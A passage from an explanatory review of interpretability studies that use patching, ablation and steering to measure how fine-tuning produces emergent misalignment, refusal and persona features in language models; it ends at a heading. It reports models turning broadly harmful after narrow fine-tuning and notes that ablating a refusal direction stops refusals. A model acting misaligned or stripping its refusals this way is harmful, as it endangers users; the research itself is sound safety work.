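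The score changed abruptly at a few positions. In Qwen2.5, these included parts of the standard system prompt and the formatting tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Adding the user's question usually made little difference. The last prompt token caused a further shift, which was moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, giving its base version the fine-tuned cache up to the end of the question left the score between 0.02 and 0.17, so nearly all the change came from the few formatting tokens that followed.

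These influential tokens are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at positions that appear every time, where it can affect every answer. This would help explain how training on medical advice can alter answers to unrelated questions, since both use the same formatting tokens.

### How the training method changes the result

The same behaviour in the same model can depend on the cache to very different degrees. Loos and Eberle retrained Qwen2.5 to answer in German with different learning rates, which set the size of each update to the weights. They then exchanged the cache for all prompt tokens except the last. The table gives the share of answers in German:

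| Training | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| All weights, learning rate 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| All weights, learning rate 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The range in the first two rows covers all the LoRA learning rates tested. With the lowest rate shown, the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to answer in German. With the higher LoRA rate, the cache is still sufficient but no longer necessary. In the last row, the natural indirect effect is only about 21 points and the total indirect effect is at most 3, although the fine-tuned models answered in German almost every time. The share of the effect mediated by the cache therefore depends on the particular training run and cannot be inferred from the fact that a model answers in German.

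### Exchanging one layer at a time

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, exchanged the activations of whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version. Both models processed the same 80 pairs of fixed answers, taken from a dataset in which people had marked which answer they preferred. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Patching the chat model's activations into the base model raised this score most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late ones. Chaudhury concludes that a small subspace in the middle of the model carries alignment with human preferences.

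The evidence for this is weak. As with stitching, exchanging the whole residual stream at a late layer should carry nearly the full effect of training. If late-layer exchanges show little effect, then either they covered less than the whole stream, or the total effect was small and the middle-layer patches exceeded it. Some of Laubrock's stitched models also fell outside the range of their parent models.

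In another test, Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations at one layer with the chat model's activations, reduced to four directions. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete activations. This edit replaces h with Ph′, so it also deletes everything the base model had computed outside those four directions. It would be surprising if such a destructive edit preserved a preference for better answers. The score may instead reflect something cruder, such as answer length, since an edit that makes every token less likely lowers the log-probability of a longer answer more.

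In a regression predicting the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations, only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. Chaudhury treats this as further evidence of localisation, but the coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger change at that layer went with a smaller gain. The study also compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the chat model's other training.

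### A sharper feature that carried almost none of the change

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested a much more specific hypothesis. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that the model answers such questions by adding numbers, which it represents partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share a position because they have the same last digit. Researchers call these representations Fourier features.

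The original model answered 36.3% of the 1,074 questions correctly, and mostly failed when the number of months was large. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA raised accuracy to 71.9%. It also made the circles more regular, which suggested that clearer number representations had caused the improvement.

Todd and colleagues then trained a second LoRA only to move the representations of the starting month and the number of months to add towards ideal circles, with no feedback on whether the model's answers were right. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. This might suggest that the improved circles carried the effect, since the training targeted nothing else.

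Patching contradicted this. The researchers copied the fine-tuned model's values for the targeted Fourier features into the base model at layer 18, where the training had applied its target. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They then patched the directions along which the two models' activations differed most. The table gives the results for the model trained on the circles, with each gain as a share of the total effect of 37.0 points:

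| Patched into the base model | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 36.3% | 0% |
| Targeted Fourier features | 14 | 37.3% | 3% |
| Largest difference direction | 1 | 49.2% | 35% |
| Largest difference directions | 16 | 68.9% | 88% |
| Largest difference directions | 64 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Random directions | 64 | 37.2% | 2% |

Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions recover about 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. That figure is the patched model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's, so it includes questions the base model could already answer. Subtracting the base model's accuracy from both gives the share mediated, which is 88%.

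All these patches went from the fine-tuned model into the base model, so they measure natural indirect effects. The sharper circles are clearly not sufficient for the improvement, but they could still be necessary. Testing this would require patching their base-model values into the fine-tuned model.

A second task gave a similar result. The model had to learn where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. It represents the count roughly as a helix, and training that targeted this helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Patching the improved helix into the base model reduced the error only to 12.9.

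The choice of directions may partly explain this second failure. Todd and colleagues used probes to define the helix they targeted, and removing the probe directions from the base model had little effect at the line widths used in training. When they instead removed the three directions along which the average activation varied most with the count, the error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The model evidently uses some representation of the count, but the probes may not have found the directions that affect its output most.

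### Why the difference between two models is not an explanation

The 64 directions in the months task carry 99% of the improvement because of how the researchers chose them. They subtracted the base activation from the fine-tuned activation on every prompt and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for as much of these differences as possible. As the number of directions grows, P(h′ − h) approaches h′ − h, and the patch comes closer to replacing the whole activation. Success with 64 directions shows that the relevant change is compact at that layer, but not what the change represents, since almost any account of how training improved the model would be compatible with this result.

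Mueller and colleagues note that the whole network, treated as a single mediator, would trivially account for all of a model's behaviour, so they want a mediator to be small and selective as well as faithful to the model. A difference subspace can be small and faithful without being selective, because it contains whatever training changed, including side effects.

The position of the patch compounds the problem, because by layer 18 the fine-tuned model has already done much of the addition. The patch copies its result for the same question into the base model, so a correct answer doesn't show how the fine-tuned model learned to add. Todd and colleagues also calculated the difference directions from the same questions they used to measure accuracy, so the 73.0% may overstate how well these directions would work on new questions.

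The largest differences are also not always the important ones. In the line-breaking task, patching the 16 largest difference directions at layer 5 raised the base model's error to 16.1 characters. With 64 directions the error was 13.6, about the same as without a patch, and even 1,024 directions recovered only 68% of the improvement. Replacing the whole activation necessarily recovered all of it, because the training had changed no weights after that layer.

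Todd and colleagues tested what the 16 directions in the months task represent by replacing the values along them with averages. Each question received the average over all questions with the same sum, where June plus four months counts as 6 + 4 = 10. The base model then reached 60.5%, about two thirds of the full improvement. Averaging over questions with the same number of months to add gave only 22.2%, although the number of months explained more of the variation in the activation differences than the sum did (64% against 44%). The directions therefore mainly carry a clearer representation of the sum, which lies outside the Fourier features that the training targeted.

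## Removing or adding a feature in a finished model

Exchanging a feature's value between two models requires running both on the same text. Most studies use two simpler tests that each change only one model. Researchers ablate the feature in the fine-tuned model to see whether the new behaviour disappears, then steer the base model with the feature to see whether the behaviour appears. If both tests succeed, researchers often conclude that the feature mediates the change. But either test may give the feature a different value from the one it has in the other model, so the results usually don't fit in the four-cell table.

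### What ablation estimates

Ablating a direction v of length 1 replaces the activation h with h − (v·h)v, which sets the feature's strength to zero. In the fine-tuned model, this gives Y(1, 0), whereas the total indirect effect requires Y(1, M(0)). The drop in behaviour after ablation therefore has two parts:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, 0) = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the total indirect effect, and the second is the effect of also removing the activity the feature already had in the base model. In the worked example, returning the feature to its base value reduced misalignment from 40% to 12%. Suppose setting it to zero reduces misalignment to 4%. Ablation then removes 36 of the 38 percentage points that fine-tuning added (95%), although the total indirect effect is only 28 points (74%).

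Ablating the feature in the fine-tuned model also gives the first term of a controlled direct effect, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The second term requires ablating the feature in the base model, and, as explained earlier, even the full comparison can't establish mediation.

Zero can be an unusual value for a direction's strength. If the strength is about 10 in the base model and 12 in the fine-tuned one, setting it to zero in the fine-tuned model moves it six times as far as training did. A common alternative is mean ablation. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) defines this as replacing the feature's strength with its average over a large set of prompts. Mean ablation avoids extreme values but uses the same value for every prompt, whereas the base model's value, M(0), varies between prompts.

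Ablation measures the total indirect effect if the feature is inactive in the base model on the test prompts, because M(0) is then zero. Researchers can check this by recording the feature's strength in the base model on those prompts.

### What steering estimates

Steering the base model adds a fixed amount α to the feature and measures

Y(0, M(0) + α) − Y(0, M(0)).

This equals the natural indirect effect if α is the shift that fine-tuning produced, M(1) − M(0). That shift generally varies between prompts and token positions, so using its average gives only an approximation unless behaviour responds linearly to the feature, with the same slope for every prompt and position.

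Researchers can also steer the fine-tuned model in the opposite direction, which gives Y(1, M(1) − α). Subtracting the shift that fine-tuning produced returns the feature to its base value, and the resulting change in behaviour is the total indirect effect. Subtracting more pushes the feature below its base value, which may suppress behaviour that the feature's increase did not cause.

Researchers often increase the strength of an added feature until the behaviour is strong or the text starts to break down. The shift they add may be far larger than the natural one.

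### A dose three times the natural shift

Suppose that fine-tuning raises a feature by 2 units and the misalignment rate from 0% to 20%. Steering the base model gives these invented results:

| Amount added | Multiple of the natural shift | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 2% |
| 4 units | 2 | 9% |
| 6 units | 3 | 24% |

At three times the natural shift, the feature has an effect of 24 points and seems to explain 120% of the change. The natural indirect effect is only 2 points, or 10%. Dividing the 24 points by three gives 8 points, which is still four times the true figure, because the effect isn't proportional to the size of the shift.

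Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, measured a real dose curve. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same 6,000 coding prompts. The average difference was their steering vector, so a strength of 1 corresponds to the average natural shift on those prompts. They then steered the base model and counted coherent harmful answers to 313 harmful requests:

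| Strength | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 19.81% of the requests, and the unsteered base model gave none. Steering produced one harmful answer at the natural strength and nearly twice as many as fine-tuning at 2.5 times that strength. At strength 5 it produced none, but only four of the 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so this doesn't mean the model became safe.

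The result at strength 1 suggests that the average shift alone has almost no effect in the base model. This measurement isn't an exact natural indirect effect, because the vector came from coding prompts and the shift on harmful requests may differ. Averaging also discards any variation in the shift between prompts, which could matter a great deal.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered six models at a strength of 3 and found that steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all of them. They conclude that steering can amplify the risk from narrow fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B is the most revealing case for mediation, because adding a large multiple of the training shift increased a behaviour that training had made slightly rarer. On the same 313 requests, its rate of harmful answers fell from 2.24% to 0.64% after fine-tuning, but rose to 20.45% when they steered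 the base model.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provided the template for many later claims of this kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a candidate direction. Ablating it at every layer made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

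The cause in this study is the harmfulness of the request, and the weights stay the same. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at its original size, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, so their steering test reasonably approximates the natural indirect effect of a harmful request. But it doesn't show how much of the effect of safety training passes through the direction. Measuring that would require swapping the direction's value between a chat model and the same model before chat training.

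Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also question whether refusal has only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, they calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing a dangerous request or declining a task that the model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Steering with any of them nonetheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, but it changed the style of the refusals.

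Steering is a poor way to identify a mediator when several quite different directions all produce the behaviour, because success with one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Ablation distinguished the directions better. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. Joad and colleagues say that they did not design their interventions to establish causal mediation.

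*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other findings that complicate the original account. One study found families of directions that can control refusal. Another separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues applied the same two tests to emergent misalignment. The strongest of their 1,000 candidate features was the toxic persona, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

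OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the model trained on bad legal advice.

Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths by their effect on the text. They first used a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. For the 40 most promising features, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They did the same with negative strengths in the misaligned models. They did not match the strengths to the shift that fine-tuning produced, so the results do not estimate either indirect effect.

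The shift in a feature that fine-tuning produces seems to have less effect on its own than steering does. OpenAI notes that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short, whereas fine-tuning caused subtler changes. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, but the misalignment score stayed at zero. The score rose above zero only at around 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

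The study also provides evidence about the first half of the proposed pathway, from training to the feature. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting the incorrect advice in the training data and worse at predicting almost all of the correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours an increase in this feature. This helps explain why the feature rises, but it doesn't show how much of the later misalignment depends on that rise.

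Features other than the toxic persona are also involved. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. No fine-tuned model showed a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any one feature.

### Features that fall during training

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest fall is active at the start of an assistant's answer and on clear, practical explanations. Steering it upwards in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1%, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

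Many of the features that restored good behaviour in this way rarely caused misalignment when the researchers reduced them in the original GPT-4o. The researchers interpret these features as protecting against misalignment and the toxic persona as actively causing it.

That account is plausible, but the steering strengths make it hard to confirm. The researchers steered every feature by 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, regardless of how much the feature had changed during training. A large increase in the assistant feature could override misalignment that arose elsewhere, so reducing misalignment this way doesn't show that the feature's decrease caused it. Subtracting the toxic persona feature also nearly eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model. If we treated each result as the share of the effect mediated by that feature, the two shares would add up to almost 200%.

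### One direction across several fine-tuned models

If a feature carries emergent misalignment in general, it should have the same effect in models other than the one where researchers found it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. According to Wang and colleagues' description of the study, Soligo's team computed a direction by subtracting one misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the original aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating it from other misaligned models, including ones trained on different data, made them more aligned.

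This transfer is good evidence that different training runs rely on a shared representation, and it is unlikely to be an accident of one run or dataset. But it doesn't measure how much of each model's misalignment comes from a change in activation along the direction. The direction separates misaligned text from aligned text, so the model may need it to write any hostile answer, including a villain's speech that a user asks for. Removing it could then suppress misalignment in every fine-tuned model even if fine-tuning had changed something else. Setting the activation along the direction to its value in the base model on the same text would distinguish a change along the direction from a change elsewhere.

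Soligo and colleagues also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment by applying the same method to narrower sets of answers. As with refusal, a general direction that controls the behaviour can coexist with more specialised ones.

Even subtracting a direction taken from the difference between two models doesn't always restore the original behaviour. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes subtracting the average difference between the fine-tuned and base activations from a misaligned model that processes both images and text. Subtracting it once would have returned the average activation at that layer to its base value. The researchers subtracted 1.7 times the difference, the most they could while keeping answers coherent, and recovery was still incomplete. Further training on harmless data worked better, lowering the average misalignment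 score from 71 to 41.

### Powerful features that training barely moved

The broadest test in open models is in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues. They fine-tuned four models on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separate copies on good advice in the same fields. They compared the two versions to exclude features that changed only because of the subject. From the 200 features that rose or fell most in each field, they selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steered the model with each one.

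For every feature, they reported the highest misalignment rate at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. About 20% of the selected features produced misalignment in the aligned models. The table compares the best feature in each model with the highest rate from fine-tuning in any of the three fields:

| Model | Best feature, steered | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
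| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62% comes from a feature for "jailbreaks", prompts that try to make an assistant adopt an evil or uncensored personality. It shows that the feature can strongly control behaviour, but it could be the indirect effect of fine-tuning through the feature only if other changes during training counteracted a large part of that effect. A much simpler explanation is that the steering was stronger than the shift fine-tuning produced in the feature. Each figure is also the best result from many features and strengths, tested on only eight questions, so it is probably somewhat too high even as a measure of control.

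Vetter and colleagues ruled out the alternative explanation that any strong disturbance makes a model misaligned. They steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the same pool of features that had shifted most. The average best misalignment rate was 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had selected by meaning.

The size of a feature's shift during training did not predict how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. An indirect effect depends on both. In the simple linear model from earlier, the natural indirect effect is c·(m₁ − m₀), where c is how much behaviour changes per unit of the feature and m₁ − m₀ is the feature's shift. Steering tests c, and comparing activations measures m₁ − m₀. A feature that strongly affects behaviour may carry little of the change in behaviour if training barely moved it.

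Training can move a feature in the opposite direction to the steering that produces the behaviour. In Gemma 3, steering a feature for advocating lethal force upwards produced misaligned answers 12.5% of the time, but training on harmful security advice had lowered that feature. If the feature contributed to the trained model's misalignment, lowering it would have reduced that misalignment.

The features that best caused misalignment also did not always suppress it well. Subtracting the jailbreak feature from the misaligned Gemma 3 models reduced misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after medical training, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% after legal training. Subtracting a feature for AI domination reduced the legal rate more, to 8.8%. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the strongest features for causing misalignment did not consistently suppress it across fields.

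Dupre la Tour and Mossing offer a way to search for features that combine a strong response with real activity. Their attribution score estimates how much a given answer's loss, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, would rise if mean ablation removed the feature:

score = −(g·v)((a − ā)·v).

Here v is the feature's direction, a is the model's activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the activation. The score was averaged over the prompt, and misaligned answers were compared with aligned ones. The 100 top-ranked features included more that could raise or lower misalignment than the 100 features whose activity changed most.

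This score uses only one model, but a small change would bring it closer to mediation analysis. If a comes from the fine-tuned model, replacing ā with the base model's activation on the same text gives a first estimate of the total indirect effect on the loss. Using the base model's gradient instead gives an estimate of the natural indirect effect. Both estimates assume that the response is nearly linear between the two activations. The dose curve in Qwen3.5-27B shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

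### Readable traces of the training data

A steering vector may carry the subject of the training data as well as the behaviour being studied. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows this in 33 fine-tuned models. Six had emergent misalignment, and most of the others had learned false facts, such as incorrect advice about baking cakes.

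The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on the first few words of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at a middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the training, but when the researchers converted the averaged differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. Adding these differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made its answers resemble that data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

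An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent without them that could send 50 prompts to each model.

These tools are excellent for discovering what training changed, but the steering results are limited as evidence of mediation because they show what an exaggerated version of the training would produce. The researchers pushed the fine-tuned model further in the direction it had already moved, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent.

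In the same study, Minder and colleagues also exchanged values between models trained on false facts and their base models. They replaced the fine-tuned model's strength along the difference direction with the base model's strength on the same text. This gives Y(1, M(0)), where the outcome is the loss on a text. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, so the direction carries part of what they learned. Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model became slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers infer that the direction is a form of overfitting, in which the model applies the training topic everywhere.

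The researchers used differences between the base model's activations at random positions in chat text as a stricter baseline than random directions. Swapping these differences had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, even with only one ordinary text for every ten training examples. Strong traces may therefore be peculiar to very narrow training, and a direction that stands out in these models may be much harder to find after broader fine-tuning.

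### Which cells the studies measured

This table uses the same notation as the four-cell table. For Arditi and colleagues, 1 is the chat model and 0 is the same model before chat training. For Vetter and colleagues, 0 is the aligned models.

| Study | Cells measured | Cells not measured | Tests outside the four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Y(1, M(1)) | The other three | Chat model with the direction removed or added |
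| Wang and colleagues | Y(0, M(0)), Y(1, M(1)) | Y(0, M(1)), Y(1, M(0)) | Base model steered up, fine-tuned models steered down |
| Soligo and colleagues | Y(0, M(0)), Y(1, M(1)) | Y(0, M(1)), Y(1, M(0)) | Base model steered up, direction removed from several fine-tuned models |
| Vetter and colleagues | Y(0, M(0)), Y(1, M(1)) | Y(0, M(1)), Y(1, M(0)) | Aligned models steered up, misaligned models steered down |
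| Cao and colleagues | Y(0, M(0)), Y(1, M(1)); Y(0, M(1)) approximately, at strength 1 | Y(1, M(0)) | Base model steered at higher strengths |
| Minder and colleagues, exchange | Y(1, M(1)), Y(1, M(0)), for loss on text | Y(0, M(1)) | Fine-tuned model steered further up |

Filling in the missing cells would often take little extra work. Wang and colleagues had already recorded how much each feature's activity rose on their test questions. Adding that average rise to the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models, would have given approximate values for both cells. Marking the shift that fine-tuning produced on a dose curve would also show readers whether the reported effect occurs at a strength that training reached.

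## Blocking a feature during training

Ablation and steering act on a model after training. Researchers can also block a feature during fine-tuning, then lift the block and test the resulting model. This tests whether the behaviour can form without the feature, not whether the ordinary fine-tuned model expresses the behaviour through that feature.

Let 1 stand for the ordinary fine-tuned weights, as before, and 1′ for the weights from a blocked run. Blocking measures

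Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1′, M(1′)),

whereas the total indirect effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). The total indirect effect compares two runs of the same weights that differ only in the feature. In the blocking comparison, every weight can differ, because the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss) works around the block at every step. The blocked model is therefore not the original model with one path cut.

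### How the two answers can disagree

Suppose the strength of a behaviour is 3a + b, where a is the feature under test and b is a weaker alternative. Both start at zero, and the training target is a strength of 10. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a grows three times as fast as b, and training ends at a = 3 and b = 1. The feature then supplies 9 of the 10 units, so resetting it to zero in the finished model removes 90% of the behaviour.

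If we hold a at zero throughout training, only b can change, and it rises until it reaches 10. The blocked model shows the full behaviour, so blocking had no effect, even though the feature carried 90% of the behaviour in the ordinary model.

The length of training also matters, because the blocked run closes the gap at a tenth of the ordinary run's speed. When the ordinary run reaches a strength of 9, the blocked run has reached only about 2. A researcher who stopped both runs at that point would conclude that blocking worked.

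Conversely, a feature might be useful early in training and redundant later, once other weights produce the same behaviour. Blocking it during training would prevent the behaviour, while removing it from the finished model would change little.

### Three operations

Most training-time interventions follow the same steps:

1. Choose a direction v of length 1 and one or more layers.
2. On every forward pass during training, edit the activation h at those layers and let the later layers continue from the edited activation.
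3. Calculate the loss and update the weights as usual.
4. After training, remove the edit and test the model.

The operations differ in the second step. Projection removes the v component from h, replacing h with h − (v·h)v, as in ablation on finished models. During training, it also removes the v component from the gradient passed back to earlier layers, so the loss no longer pushes those layers to strengthen or weaken the feature. Preventative steering adds the unwanted feature, replacing h with h + αv, while steering away subtracts it, giving h − αv.

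Adding a harmful feature in order to prevent it sounds backwards, but simple arithmetic explains the idea. Suppose the model fits the training data best when the later layers receive s more units of the feature than the base model supplies. If the edit already adds α units, the weights only have to learn to supply the remaining s − α. This table uses s = 2 and α = 2:

| Edit during training | Increase the weights learn to supply | Increase after removing the edit |
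|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Add 2 units | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 units | 4 | 4 |
| Project the feature out | No pressure from the loss | Not determined |

This account assumes that the optimiser compensates exactly and has no other way to fit the data. Both assumptions may fail in real models, but the arithmetic shows why adding and subtracting a direction should have opposite effects, and why projection is a different operation from both.

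### Preventative steering in practice

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, using the trait directions whose shifts correlated with behaviour across their fine-tuned models. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested it with an "evil" direction taken from a model's answers under evil and helpful system prompts. Adding this direction during supervised fine-tuning was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment, but interfered with the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. Under reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning its task at all.

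The method works less well when the training data directly shows the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three chat models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the measured trait to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training while adding up to three times the trait vector, which is the average difference between answers with and without the trait. Sycophancy fell to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, but hallucination stayed between 70% and 95%. If the optimiser had no other way to produce hallucinations, the largest addition should have prevented them. However, each result comes from a single training run and from steering at one layer.

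The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, mostly at steering strengths that left hallucination above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted the damage that the hallucination data did to refusals. Either way, the vector affected more than the trait it was meant to represent, so a change in behaviour after this kind of training can't be attributed to that trait alone.

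### When misalignment comes back

The best evidence that training can find another route comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a penalty instead of a fixed edit. First they found 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered. Then they fine-tuned the model with an extra term in the loss:

λ · average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

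Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the base model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features whose activity falls during misaligned training, the penalty reverses the sign of the difference. The penalty applies only when a feature's activity moves past its base value in the harmful direction. This makes it closer to the comparison in mediation analysis than projection is, since projection sets a feature to zero.

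After one pass through a dataset of bad financial advice, ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. A weaker penalty gave a better trade-off. Averaged over six kinds of training data, it reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and the narrow bad behaviour fell by only about 4%. Penalising random features did not have this effect.

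When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They tested where the new route ran:

- They froze every layer after layer 20, and misalignment still returned. Changes in later layers were therefore not required.
- They replaced the whole layer-20 activation with the base model's at each generated token, which eliminated the misalignment. The signal was already present at that layer.
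- They searched layer 20 again and found other features that could control misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

The most likely explanation is that earlier layers learned to use features outside the original 20. When Chen and colleagues penalised changes along a trait direction, the model similarly came to represent the trait along other directions. In both cases, the penalised features could have carried much of the behaviour in training without the penalty, even though the model could eventually learn it without them.

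### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It projects out directions during training, as described above, but people first choose the directions. The researchers compare a base model with a misaligned fine-tuned version, find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and interpret them to decide which to remove. They then fine-tune the base model again with those directions projected out, and test it without the projection.

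Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using directions from principal component analysis, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The human choice matters because, according to Nadaf, projecting out the leading principal components without interpreting them also removed misalignment but destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as the projection, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

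A tenfold reduction in misalignment shows that the chosen directions matter a great deal to how it forms under this training recipe. Showing that they carry 90% of the misalignment in the ordinary fine-tuned model would require an exchange in that model.

### Nadaf's projection experiment

Nadaf applied the same projection during training and afterwards, using directions taken from the model before any misaligned fine-tuning. To find these directions, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. The differences in activation between the two runs gave a "persona subspace" of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

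The main experiments fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA. "Narrow behaviour" in the table is the share of answers to financial questions that followed the training data:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace projected out during training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out during training | 27.5% | 89.4% |
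| Published misaligned model, unmodified | 27.9% | – |
| Persona subspace projected out of that model | 17.7% | – |
| Random subspace projected out of that model | 28.2% | – |

The 0.0% misalignment rate is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. Misalignment was also absent at every checkpoint during training, and it was only 0.024% after a second pass through the data. Part of the persona subspace overlaps with a direction linked to the model's normal assistant character, but removing that overlap first didn't change the result.

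In the finished model, the same projection removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the trained model may also express misalignment by other routes, or that projection may be a weaker intervention after training than during it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The 36% is not an exact total indirect effect, because the projection sets the subspace to zero instead of its base value.

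Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the original model, at strengths measured as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 0.15 to 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.3. A random vector produced no misaligned answers at these strengths. The 45.4% exceeds the fine-tuned model's own rate, possibly because the strengths weren't matched to the shift that fine-tuning produces.

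### Why filtering the weight updates did nothing

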